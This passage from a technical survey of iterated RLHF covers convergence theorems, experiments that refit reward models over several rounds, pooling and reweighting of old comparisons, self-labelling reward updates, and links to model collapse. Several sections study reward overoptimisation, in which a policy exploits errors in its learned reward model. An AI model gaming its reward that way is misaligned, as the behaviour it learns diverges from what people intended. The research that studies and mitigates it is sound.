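so the average shortfall per round falls roughly like $1/T$. Earlier work had reached this rate by using optimism.

Greedy sampling works because of the limit on policy changes described earlier. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function makes a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also accurate, up to that factor, on the optimal policy's responses.

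Taking one response from the reference policy also keeps the comparisons informative. In the apology example at β = 0.1, about 900 of every 1,000 pairs are informative, compared with fewer than one when both responses come from the trained policy.

Wu and colleagues also prove a version for a single batch, with explicit constants. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, it is enough to have

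$$n \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\Delta}$$

The table uses $N = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.1$.

| β | Largest increase in a response's probability | Comparisons that guarantee the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 176,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 178 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 7.8 trillion |

At β = 1, one batch of practical size is enough, so the developer doesn't need to iterate. However, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful once training changes the policy substantially.

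The result is therefore consistent with Xie and colleagues' two-response example, in which learning is slow. Greedy sampling has a good rate in $T$ but may incur a factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$. Deliberate exploration can replace this factor with $C_{\text{cov}}$. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling did only slightly worse than optimistic methods. That setting favours greedy sampling, because at β = 1 the reference already covers every possible optimum well.

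The same rates provably hold for general preferences, but with larger constants. For the settings in the table's first row, the single-batch bound rises from 12,000 to 9.5 million.

### The exponential in the reward range

Lowering $\beta$ makes the bounds very large, and so do the factors $1/\gamma^2$, $e^{2R}$ and $e^B$, which come from the labels. People choose a response 99.3% of the time if its reward is 5 higher than the other's, and 99.97% of the time if it is 8 higher. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons, although the difference hardly affects which response people would pick.

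*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose guarantee has no exponential dependence on the reward range. This disproves Xie and colleagues' view that the dependence is intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this line of work measures preference regret, which is based on win probabilities instead of rewards. Under this measure, a learner doesn't need to know whether a reward gap is 5 or 8. The theory is therefore more relevant to prompts on which one answer is clearly better, but the learner still needs data that include the better answer.

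### What each theorem assumes

| Assumption | Xiong and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | a shortfall can remain with unlimited data |
| Accurate Bradley-Terry labels | yes | yes | no | yes | in one of two versions | fitted scores can depend on who supplied the responses |
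| Coverage | few features | coverability | small eluder coefficient | good reference policy | follows from the KL penalty, at a cost of $e^{1/\beta}$ | exponentially many comparisons in some cases |
| Exact optimisation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | the optimisation error adds to the shortfall |
| Fixed preferences | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | old labels bias the fit |
| All past data kept | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | old uncertainty can return |
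| Fixed reference policy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | the policy can collapse |

Xie and colleagues take a well-specified model to mean that the class of candidate policies contains $\pi^*$, while Ye and colleagues require the class of preference models to contain the true preferences, which may be cyclic.

Careless labelling causes a mild failure. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, but annotators answer at random in 20% of comparisons. A then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is 1.52 instead of 2.20. At β = 0.5 with a uniform reference, the policy chooses A 95% of the time instead of 99%. More data doesn't correct this error, although the fitted reward still ranks A above B.

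Changing preferences can do more damage. If people preferred A 70% of the time in the first half of the data and 30% in the second, a model fitted to both halves will keep predicting 50%, no matter how precisely it estimates that number.

Imperfect policy training is easier to account for in the analysis of Xiong and colleagues. If the trained policy's learned reward minus its KL penalty is $\xi$ below the maximum achievable, the expression for the policy's shortfall gains a term of at most $\xi$. However, there is no useful bound on $\xi$ when PPO is used to train a language model.

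### Why greedy refitting can succeed or collapse

Wu and colleagues prove that greedy refitting succeeds, while Chen and colleagues prove that a similar loop can cycle or collapse. The assumption of a well-specified reward explains much of this difference. Under that assumption, the true reward is the best fit to comparisons from any policy, so with enough data the policy no longer influences the next reward model.

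The assumption fails in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, where the medium answer is best but the reward model can only score length. At β = 0.1, the loop alternated between long and short answers. Suppose the developer switches to the sampling scheme of Wu and colleagues, with one response from the reference in each pair and all data pooled. With unlimited comparisons per round, the fitted weights on length are 0.34, 0.00, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.10, and the loop settles. But its policy gives the medium answer only 47% of the time, while the best policy at this β gives it more than 99.9% of the time. The shortfall is 0.47, and reducing it would take a better reward model, not more data.

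Even if every refit finds the true reward gap, the policy still collapses when the developer makes each trained policy the next reference. As described earlier, a 51% preference is enough to cause this. At β = 0.1, starting from a uniform policy, the better of two responses reaches 98% probability after ten rounds, whereas with a fixed reference it settles at 60%. The sample-complexity theorems assume a fixed reference, which rules out this kind of collapse.

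Cyclic preferences don't contradict the greedy result either. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the IPO loop kept moving towards whichever response beat its latest policy. Wu and colleagues' version for general preferences instead fits the whole table of win probabilities and computes its Nash policy in every round. As the fitted probabilities approach the true ones, that policy approaches the uniform policy. Their proof assumes that the developer can find each Nash policy exactly, so it doesn't cover the optimisation in which the IPO loop gets stuck.

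## Experiments that run the loop for several rounds

Real RLHF loops don't meet the assumptions behind these guarantees, so we need experiments to learn how they behave. Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic ones, using a simulated judge for four rounds and varying how each round builds on the last.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. In each round, the latest policy (410 million parameters) answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model (7 billion) labelled the better answer of each pair. A reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from these labels. The policy then trained on separate prompts. Every 300 PPO steps, Wolf and colleagues scored its answers to 2,000 held-out prompts with both the learned and the gold reward model. They ran nearly all configurations with eight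 random seeds.

At their KL coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty took only 0.02 off the score of a policy 200 nats from its starting point. If responses are 256 tokens long, a policy at that distance gives each token it samples, on average, about 2.2 times the probability that the starting policy gives it. Over a whole response, this multiplies to a factor of about $10^{87}$.

The first round was a weak baseline because its reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

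### The gap to the gold reward narrows

In the main configuration, Wolf and colleagues pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. The learned score and the gold score moved closer together with every round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration they tried.

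The difference was clearest beyond about 200 nats from the starting policy, where the gold score of a policy trained for a single round fell below zero, while policies restarted from the supervised model still had positive scores in round four. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so the size of the fall matters more than whether the score is negative.

Pooling makes this result hard to interpret, because the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from 1,000. More data would have helped even if it had all come from the original policy, and Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with 4,000 comparisons from that policy. But they also ran the loop with only the newest 1,000 comparisons in each round. This did somewhat worse than pooling but much better than a single round, so collecting data from the latest policy helped even when the amount of data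 stayed the same.

The version that uses only the newest data matches the theory most closely, because its loop has no memory. It was the only configuration to run with four seeds instead of eight, because computing power was limited.

### What average scores hide

Two reward models can have the same average score and still rate responses very differently. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled the learned scores and the gold scores to mean 0 and variance 1, because shifting all scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which policy earns more. With $u, u'$ for two rescaled learned scores and $v, v'$ for two rescaled gold scores,

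$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

The function $k$ is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel.

Suppose the gold model rates half of all responses −1 and the other half +1, while the learned model rates 90% of them −1/3 and 10% of them +3. Both sets of ratings have mean 0 and variance 1, but with $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD between them is 0.28. The difference matters for training because the learned model rates a small group of responses far above the rest, and the policy will move towards that group.

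With pooled data, the MMD first fell during policy training, as the policy came to resemble the one that had supplied the comparisons. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. The average scores alone would have overstated the agreement. When the reward model used only the newest comparisons, the MMD stayed low throughout the final round.

The two models can disagree about individual responses even when the MMD is low. If the gold scores of four responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the learned scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two distributions are identical, although the learned model ranks every pair in the wrong order. The MMD can reveal a problem in the tail of the scores, but ruling one out would require comparing the scores response by response.

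### Combining reward models from different rounds

A developer can combine the latest reward model with the earlier ones. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging the scores from all rounds nor averaging the models' weights did clearly better than using the latest model alone, possibly because averaging keeps old mistakes. In round four, the first reward model still contributes a quarter of the average score, although it was not trained on the responses that the policy now gives.

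The results were better with 160 million parameters. By round four, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest one came close to matching the results of pooling all the comparisons. Larger reward models generally did better, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that failures were more likely when the reward model lacked capacity.

### Restarting the policy or continuing from it

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy, which one formula covers. Let $w_{k-1}$ be the weights at the start of the previous round and $w'_{k-1}$ the weights at its end. The new round starts from

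$$w_k = (1-\eta)\,w_{k-1} + \eta\,w'_{k-1}$$

Each round starts from the supervised model when $\eta = 0$ and from the last policy when $\eta = 1$. Values in between keep part of what the last round changed, much like the damping that stabilised the toy loops earlier.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most reliable method. Continuing from the last policy did worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. These runs trained each reward model on a sample of comparisons from all rounds. Runs that kept that sampling but restarted the policy improved every round, so the starting point explains the difference.

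Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy to explain why the policy couldn't recover once it had a better reward model. After long optimisation, a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, and policy gradient training is then very slow to bring back better answers, as in the earlier three-response example. A lack of suitable comparisons seems a less likely cause, because by round four about 250 of the 1,000 sampled comparisons still came from the original policy. The KL penalty is also an unlikely cause. It measured distance from the overoptimised starting point, but at a coefficient of 0.0001 it could hardly have kept the policy there.

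Interpolating improved results steadily on average, but they stayed below those from restarting, and the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly didn't recover. Interpolating did much better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the early rounds then damaged the policy less. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it could overtake restarting with more rounds, but they didn't test this.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

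Other researchers update the reward model far more often, during policy training itself. Having people label new responses at every step would be impractical, so these methods use no new human labels. R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, and SAVE, from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), take labels from the reward model's own scores. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), relies on the original comparisons and treats new responses as unlabelled data.

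| Study | When the reward model changes | Labels after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | once in each of 4 rounds | 1,000 per round from the gold model |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | every training step, about 100 in the dialogue runs | its own scores |
| Wang and colleagues | every training step | its own scores |
| Wu and Choudhury | after each of 20 PPO epochs | none |

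The earlier result that the true reward is a stable point relied on labels that don't depend on the reward model. Self-labelling breaks that assumption because the reward model's own scores determine the labels. If the model drew each label at random from its predicted probabilities, it would already fit those labels as well as possible, so every reward model would be stable, however wrong. If it instead always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, an error can grow. In the apology example, the faulty model scores the apologetic answer 1 higher, so it would label that answer the winner every time. The loss on that label, $-\log\sigma(g)$, falls as the score gap $g$ grows, so each update would make the mistake larger.

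Self-labelling can still help in practice, because one set of parameters scores all responses. If the model is right about most pairs, training on them may correct its scores on similar pairs it had got wrong.

**R2M.** At each step of the dialogue runs, the policy gives 8 responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. It updates only a small part of the reward model, which also receives the policy's hidden states (its internal activations for a response). An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores.

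An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with R2M had a length-corrected win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for the same policy gradient method with a frozen reward model. This benchmark uses a language model to compare a policy's responses with those of a reference model. R2M's reward model also became more accurate, scoring 78.6% on a public test set, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model. The test labels didn't come from the reward model, so the improvement is more than agreement with its own scores.

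A simpler version, which updated only the final scoring layer and didn't use the hidden states, reached 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2, better than the frozen reward model. But its win rate on a summarisation task was 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for the frozen reward model and 81.6% for full R2M. The paper describes the simpler version as better than the unmodified algorithms, which is true for dialogue but not for summarisation.

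**SAVE**, by Wang and colleagues, adds a component that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad. SAVE at first leaves out responses that score close to the prediction, then includes more of them as training goes on.

SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. Wang and colleagues also ran it with a fixed policy, a rare direct test of how much the feedback loop contributes, and the average reached 76.5. By this estimate, 0.8 of the 1.3 points depended on the policy changing in response to the reward model. The estimate is fragile because about two-thirds of the difference comes from one benchmark. With a different policy, the total gain was 0.7 points, of which 0.3 depended on the policy changing.

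Small changes to the labelling rule had much larger effects. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as R2M does but without hidden states, left the overall average almost unchanged at 76.1. Replacing the predicted average with the actual average of each group of responses lowered the overall average to 68.6. One likely reason is that some responses always fall below their group's average, even when all of them are good, so the reward model learns to separate responses that don't differ in quality.

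The effects on the policy were less consistent. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, SAVE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.3% to 17.9%, but the raw win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6%. R2M, which Wang and colleagues tested in the same setting, showed the same pattern. Training a fresh policy against SAVE's final reward model worked better, giving win rates of 20.2% with the length correction and 27.7% without it. Restarting also helped in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. The policy that helped improve the reward model had itself been trained against earlier, worse versions of it.

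Wu and Choudhury tested their method, DIAL, by training a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process. After each pass of PPO, they sampled new responses and updated the reward model with two losses. One trained it on the original comparisons, and the other made its internal representations of old and new responses hard to tell apart. With three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

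Matching the representations can hide what the policy has learned. The reward is a linear function of the representations, so a perfect match would give new responses the same distribution of scores as old ones, even if the policy had become much better or much worse. Wu and Choudhury also acknowledge that the method can match old and new data in a way that doesn't transfer the right preferences.

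### Convergence, oscillation and drift

None of these experiments measured whether the reward model reached a stable point. Wolf and colleagues compared each reward model with the gold model but not with the previous round's reward model. A direct test would score the same held-out responses with reward models from consecutive rounds, then compare the scores after removing any constant difference for each prompt. Training two reward models on the same round's data with different seeds would show how much scores vary from training alone. If scores from consecutive rounds differed no more than that, the reward model would be stable as far as anyone could measure.

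Shrinking gains are weak evidence that the loop reached a stable point. If the gold reward grew like the logarithm of the number of rounds, it would never stop growing, but the fourth round would add only 0.29 units, compared with 0.69 for the second, and a plot of four rounds would seem to level off. Pooling also slows the loop, because new comparisons make up a shrinking share of the data. In the DIAL experiment, Wu and Choudhury halved the learning rates every five epochs to reduce instability. By the last five epochs, the rates were an eighth of their original values, so the changes would have become smaller whether or not the loop was near a stable point.

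Gold scores are also a poor way to detect oscillation. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, the policy alternated between short and long, but a plot of the true reward would have been almost flat from the second round on because both had a true reward of 0. Tracking features such as response length separately for each seed would show the oscillation, but averaging across seeds could hide it if they alternate out of step. The simulated judge also rules out one cause of oscillation, cyclic preferences, because a gold model that gives each response a single score can't have them.

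The evidence for drift is stronger. Starting each round from the last policy carried damage from one round into the next, and one self-labelling rule made a good reward model about 7 points less accurate. Slower drift would be hard to see in four rounds. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor to run four rounds of each configuration with one seed, so 100 rounds would take more than five weeks.

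The use of a gold model limits how far the positive results extend. The gold model applies the same standard in every round, whereas people get tired, disagree and change their minds. It is also a learned reward model, so its scores may become unreliable on responses 200 nats away from the starting policy. A rising gold score there could partly reflect errors that the gold model shares with the reward model being retrained. Having people compare a few hundred responses from each round would help show whether the policy had really improved.

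## Keeping, replacing or reweighting old comparisons

A developer who reaches round four has three batches of comparisons from earlier policies. They can fit the next reward model to the newest comparisons alone, pool the comparisons from all rounds, or sample a fixed number from all rounds. They can also reweight old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce.

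The choice among the four options matters only when data are limited or the reward model is misspecified, because otherwise all four recover the true reward.

### Why pooling damps the loop

In the earlier straight-line toy loop, responses are numbers, the true utility peaks at 2, and the reward model is a line with slope $w$. At β = 0.5, training gives a policy with mean $2w$. Replacing the data every round made $w$ swing more and more widely.

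Now suppose the developer pools equal batches from all rounds. The reference policy's responses lie around 0, so the first fit has slope 2 and the next policy has mean 4. Half the pooled data then lie around 0 and half around 4. True utility is symmetric around 2, so its rise on one side cancels its fall on the other, and the second fit has slope 0. The policy's mean returns to 0, and the third fit has a slope of about 0.15.

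| Refits so far | Slope, newest data only | Slope, pooled data | Policy mean, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | −10 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 6 | −42 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 | −682 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 20 | −699,050 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Stable value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Pooling helps here because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the training set, which limits how far one refit can move the reward model. The benefit doesn't come from reducing noise, since both versions assume unlimited data in every round.

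This is easiest to see if the developer fits utility differences within pairs, as a reward model does, with both responses in a pair coming from the same policy. All the policies in the toy have the same variance, so the pooled slope is then simply the average of the slopes that each batch would give alone. If $g_k$ is the slope that the newest batch would give, the update is

$$w_k = w_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\,(g_k - w_{k-1})$$

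Replacement moves all the way to $g_k$, while pooling moves only $1/k$ of the way. Replacement multiplies the distance from the stable slope by $-1/\beta$ each round, and pooling multiplies it by

$$1 - \frac{1 + 1/\beta}{k}$$

At β = 0.5, this factor is −2 in the first round, −0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. The slopes are 2, 0 and 0.67, so the loop reaches the stable value exactly in the third round.

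Very hard optimisation can delay the damping for longer than a developer is likely to keep retraining. At β = 0.1, the factor is larger than 1 in magnitude for the first five rounds, so the distance from the stable slope keeps growing. It is 210 times its starting value after four rounds and 252 times after five, then shrinks, reaching zero only in round 11.

Pooling also makes retraining converge in the earlier example where the reward model can score only length. Under replacement at β = 0.1, the policy alternated between short and long answers and almost never gave the medium answer, which was better. With pooled data, the fitted weights on length are 0.34, 0.10, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.06, approaching the stable value of 0.065. The policy then gives the medium answer about 47% of the time, the same share as in the earlier version that took one response in each pair from the reference policy.

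Sampling a fixed number of comparisons equally from all rounds gives, on average, the same fit as pooling them all, so it damps the loop equally but adds noise. A developer can also give recent rounds more weight, as Rank and colleagues do when reusing samples in slowly shifting environments. This keeps the reward model's updates from becoming too small to track a changing policy.

### What old data cost a misspecified model

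Pooling makes the reward model fit responses that the policy no longer gives. In the table's tenth refit, the newest batch comes from a policy with mean 0.89. The best line for that batch has a slope of 1.11, while the pooled line has a slope of 0.48.

Most of this discrepancy comes from the batch around 4, which the developer collected eight rounds earlier. Removing that batch would raise the pooled slope to 1.52. The newest policy gives a response of 4 or more less than 0.1% of the time, yet a tenth of the training data still lies around 4. Those responses are also far from the rest, so they strongly affect the slope of a least-squares line.

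Fitting differences within pairs removes this extra pull, but the reward model's slope is still an average of the batches' best slopes. In the third round at β = 0.5, the three batches have best slopes of 2, −2 and 2, and the model's slope is 0.67, which is not near any of them.

A reward model that could represent the peak at 2 could fit the data around 0 and around 4 at the same time, so keeping old comparisons would only make its estimates more precise. The case for discarding old data is therefore strongest when the reward model is too simple to fit both.

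### What happened in the simulations

Wolf and colleagues compared replacing, pooling and sampling. In each round, they restarted the policy from the supervised model and used only the latest reward model. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. Sampling did only slightly better than replacement. The same ranking had already appeared in round two.

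Pooled data are both more plentiful and older than replacement data, so comparing pooling with replacement mixes two effects. The sampling runs help separate them. By round four, the designs were as follows.

| Source of comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 4,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only | replacement | not tested |
| All four rounds | sampling | pooling |

Sampling and replacement use the same number of comparisons, so their similar results suggest that including older data made little difference at that size. Pooling and sampling use the same mix of rounds, so pooling's advantage probably came from more data. Wolf and colleagues draw the same conclusion and note that it fits earlier findings on the size of reward model training sets.

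However, no run used 4,000 comparisons from the newest policy, so we can't tell whether old comparisons are as useful as new ones in a larger data set. Old data might hurt more in a larger set, because errors from misspecification matter more as noise shrinks. The replacement runs also had only four random seeds, so a small difference from sampling is hard to interpret.

Pooling has a practical advantage for a developer with a limited labelling budget, because the old comparisons are already labelled, even if they are less useful than new ones. But it requires more training. Over four equal rounds, pooling trains on 10 batches in total, compared with 4 for replacement. Wolf and colleagues also tried a version of sampling that used each prompt exactly once, but it did only slightly better than allowing repeats.

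Fresh data can also be worse than data from elsewhere when the policy is weak. In two-round experiments by Sun and colleagues, the small model Phi-2 started with a win rate of 5.8%. One round of training on its own responses lowered this to 4.2%, while training on a fixed data set raised it to 6.0%. The fixed data came from other models and the training method was DPO, so this isn't a direct test of keeping a policy's own old comparisons.

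### Reweighting comparisons towards the current policy

Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to correct a misspecified reward model for the shift in the policy's responses without collecting any new labels. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the reward model's expected loss on comparisons from policy $\pi$, let $\phi^\circ$ minimise this loss on the starting policy $\pi_1$, and let $\phi^*$ minimise it on a later policy $\pi_i$. Then by definition

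$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

More comparisons from $\pi_1$ bring the fit closer to $\phi^\circ$, which is the wrong target. In the toy loop, unlimited data from the reference policy give a slope of 2, but the best slope is −2 once the policy's mean has moved to 4. Ackermann and colleagues call the standard procedure inconsistent for this reason. The procedure's estimate of the policy gradient also generally stays wrong with unlimited data.

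Their correction multiplies the loss on each old comparison by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to give the winner and twice as likely to give the loser as the policy that generated them, the comparison counts six times. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives exactly $\phi^*$.

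Reweighting therefore makes the reward model accurate on the current policy's outputs, but it removes the damping from pooling. In the toy loop, perfect reweighting gives the same slopes as collecting new data every round, so at β = 0.5 it produces the same growing swings if the developer restarts the policy from the reference each round.

Ackermann and colleagues instead continue training from the previous policy and measure the KL penalty relative to it. In the toy loop, this multiplies the policy's distance from the best response by $1-1/\beta$ each round. At β = 1 the policy reaches the best response in one round, at β = 2 it covers half the remaining distance each round, and at β = 0.5 it alternates between 0 and 4.

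### The weights become unusable as policies diverge

Importance weighting works poorly when a few old comparisons receive nearly all the weight. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight and falls like $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

In the toy loop, this quickly becomes a problem. If the old data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the current policy has mean $\mu$, then $N$ weighted pairs carry about as much information as $N e^{-2\mu^2}$ ordinary ones, by the usual measure of effective sample size. A set of 100,000 weighted comparisons is equivalent to about 13,500 ordinary ones at mean 1, 34 at mean 2 and less than one at mean 4. The KL divergence at those means is only 0.5, 2 and 8 nats. Reweighting also can't recover a response missing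 from the old data, because there is no comparison to give more weight to.

For their language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore make the weights nearly equal. They replace the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture that is 90% old and 10% current, which limits the ratio to 10. They then raise the ratio to the power 0.001, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Even if the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce a pair than the old one, that pair keeps a weight of about 0.9. The resulting reward model is very close to one trained on the old data with no correction.

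The method still improved results considerably. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the policies' outputs against reference answers. The last column shows the results after retraining the reward model twice on the same comparisons.

| Task and policy | Win rate, fixed reward model | Win rate, retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
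| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and the others come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on the summarisation task rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In another run with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 71.7% after two retrainings to 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549, and the policy's outputs became slightly less diverse.

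However, changing the KL penalty explains much of the improvement. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. This rose to 67.5% when the original reward model was kept but the KL penalty's reference was periodically moved to the latest policy, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about 8 of the 12 points came without retraining the reward model. Lowering β in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

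The remaining 4 points may not come from the weights either, since the ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Retraining alone could help if random variation gives the new model different errors, because the policy then stops earning reward for exploiting the old ones. Win rates also showed no clear trend across powers between 0.001 and 0.03, ranging from 70.0% to 74.3%. The clearest demonstration of importance weighting itself is a small experiment with two-dimensional actions and no flattening, where three stages of training brought the policy close to the optimum.

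Combining reweighting with fresh labels would avoid the worst of the variance problem. Suppose a developer pools equal batches from $k$ rounds, including one from the current policy, and weights each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its average probability across all $k$ policies. That average is at least $1/k$ of the current policy's probability, so no weight can exceed $k$. On average, the effective sample size is therefore at least about that of the newest batch alone. The developer would need the probability that every earlier policy gives to each response in the pool, and so would have to keep those policies or at least the probabilities of their outputs. Reweighting would also remove the damping that pooling provides.

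### Comparison with model collapse

Researchers have a similar debate about old data in work on model collapse, the deterioration of generative models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared models whose training data were replaced in each generation with models whose data accumulated alongside the original real data.

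They proved the difference for linear regression. The first model learns from real labels, and each later model learns from labels that earlier models generated with added noise. Let $v$ be the first model's expected squared error. After $n$ generations, the error is

$$\text{replace: } n\,v, \qquad \text{accumulate: } v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v$$

Under replacement, each model copies its predecessor's errors and adds new ones. Under accumulation, the noise from generation $i$ affects only $1/i$ of the data accumulated by then, so its contribution to squared error shrinks like $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) traces part of this to earlier work by Awan and Cai, who found that an estimate from one generation of synthetic data has twice the variance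 of an estimate from the real data.

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters agreed with the theory. Test loss on simple stories rose over the generations under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the kind of control missing from the reward model experiments, replacing the data in each generation but increasing the amount to match accumulation. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation didn't come only from having more data. In the linear case, the error under this control grows roughly like $\log n$.

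Accumulation didn't completely solve the problem. For a model that generated images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter result, strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse and argues that many prominent papers unrealistically assume that developers delete all their data after each generation.

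These results apply only partly to RLHF, because people label new comparisons in every round. The responses are synthetic, but the labels contain new information about the true reward, so the reward model doesn't inherit its predecessor's labelling errors. The table gives the error in both cases as a multiple of $v$, using the linear formulas with the same inputs in every round and a well-specified model.

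| Rounds | Model's own labels, replace | Model's own labels, accumulate | Human labels, replace | Human labels, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.01 |

When humans label the comparisons, replacing old comparisons with new ones doesn't make the error grow, and keeping both reduces it towards zero instead of only limiting its growth. The warnings about model collapse apply more directly to methods that label their own data, such as R2M and SAVE.

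The linear analysis also leaves out the central feature of the RLHF loop, which is that the inputs change with the policy. It keeps them the same in every generation. In RLHF, old comparisons can therefore be more useful than the formulas suggest if they cover responses that have since become rare, or less useful if the reward model is misspecified. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave fresh real data and human filtering to future work.

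Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, include human filtering in their model. Users choose one of several outputs, and the next generation learns from the chosen outputs. If it learns only from these, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually ends up with all the probability. As the number of options grows, the update approaches multiplying each output's probability by the exponential of its reward. This is the same update as RLHF with a reference policy that changes every round, and it collapses in the same way.

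Mixing enough data from a fixed reference distribution into every round provably leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. The proof may require far more reference data than necessary. Suppose preferences stay fixed and users prefer the best output to the worst 88% of the time. The proof's sensitivity bound then guarantees stability only if chosen outputs make up less than about 0.7% of the training data. Even if users chose at random, which would leave the distribution unchanged, the same bound would allow at most about 17%.

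In RLHF, keeping old comparisons doesn't provide this protection by itself, because the reference data in this model train the generator directly, whereas old comparisons train only the reward model. Pooling old and new comparisons therefore doesn't prevent the collapse described earlier, in which each trained policy becomes the next reference. Pooling also assumes that people would still give the old comparisons the same labels.

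## What developers report from production pipelines

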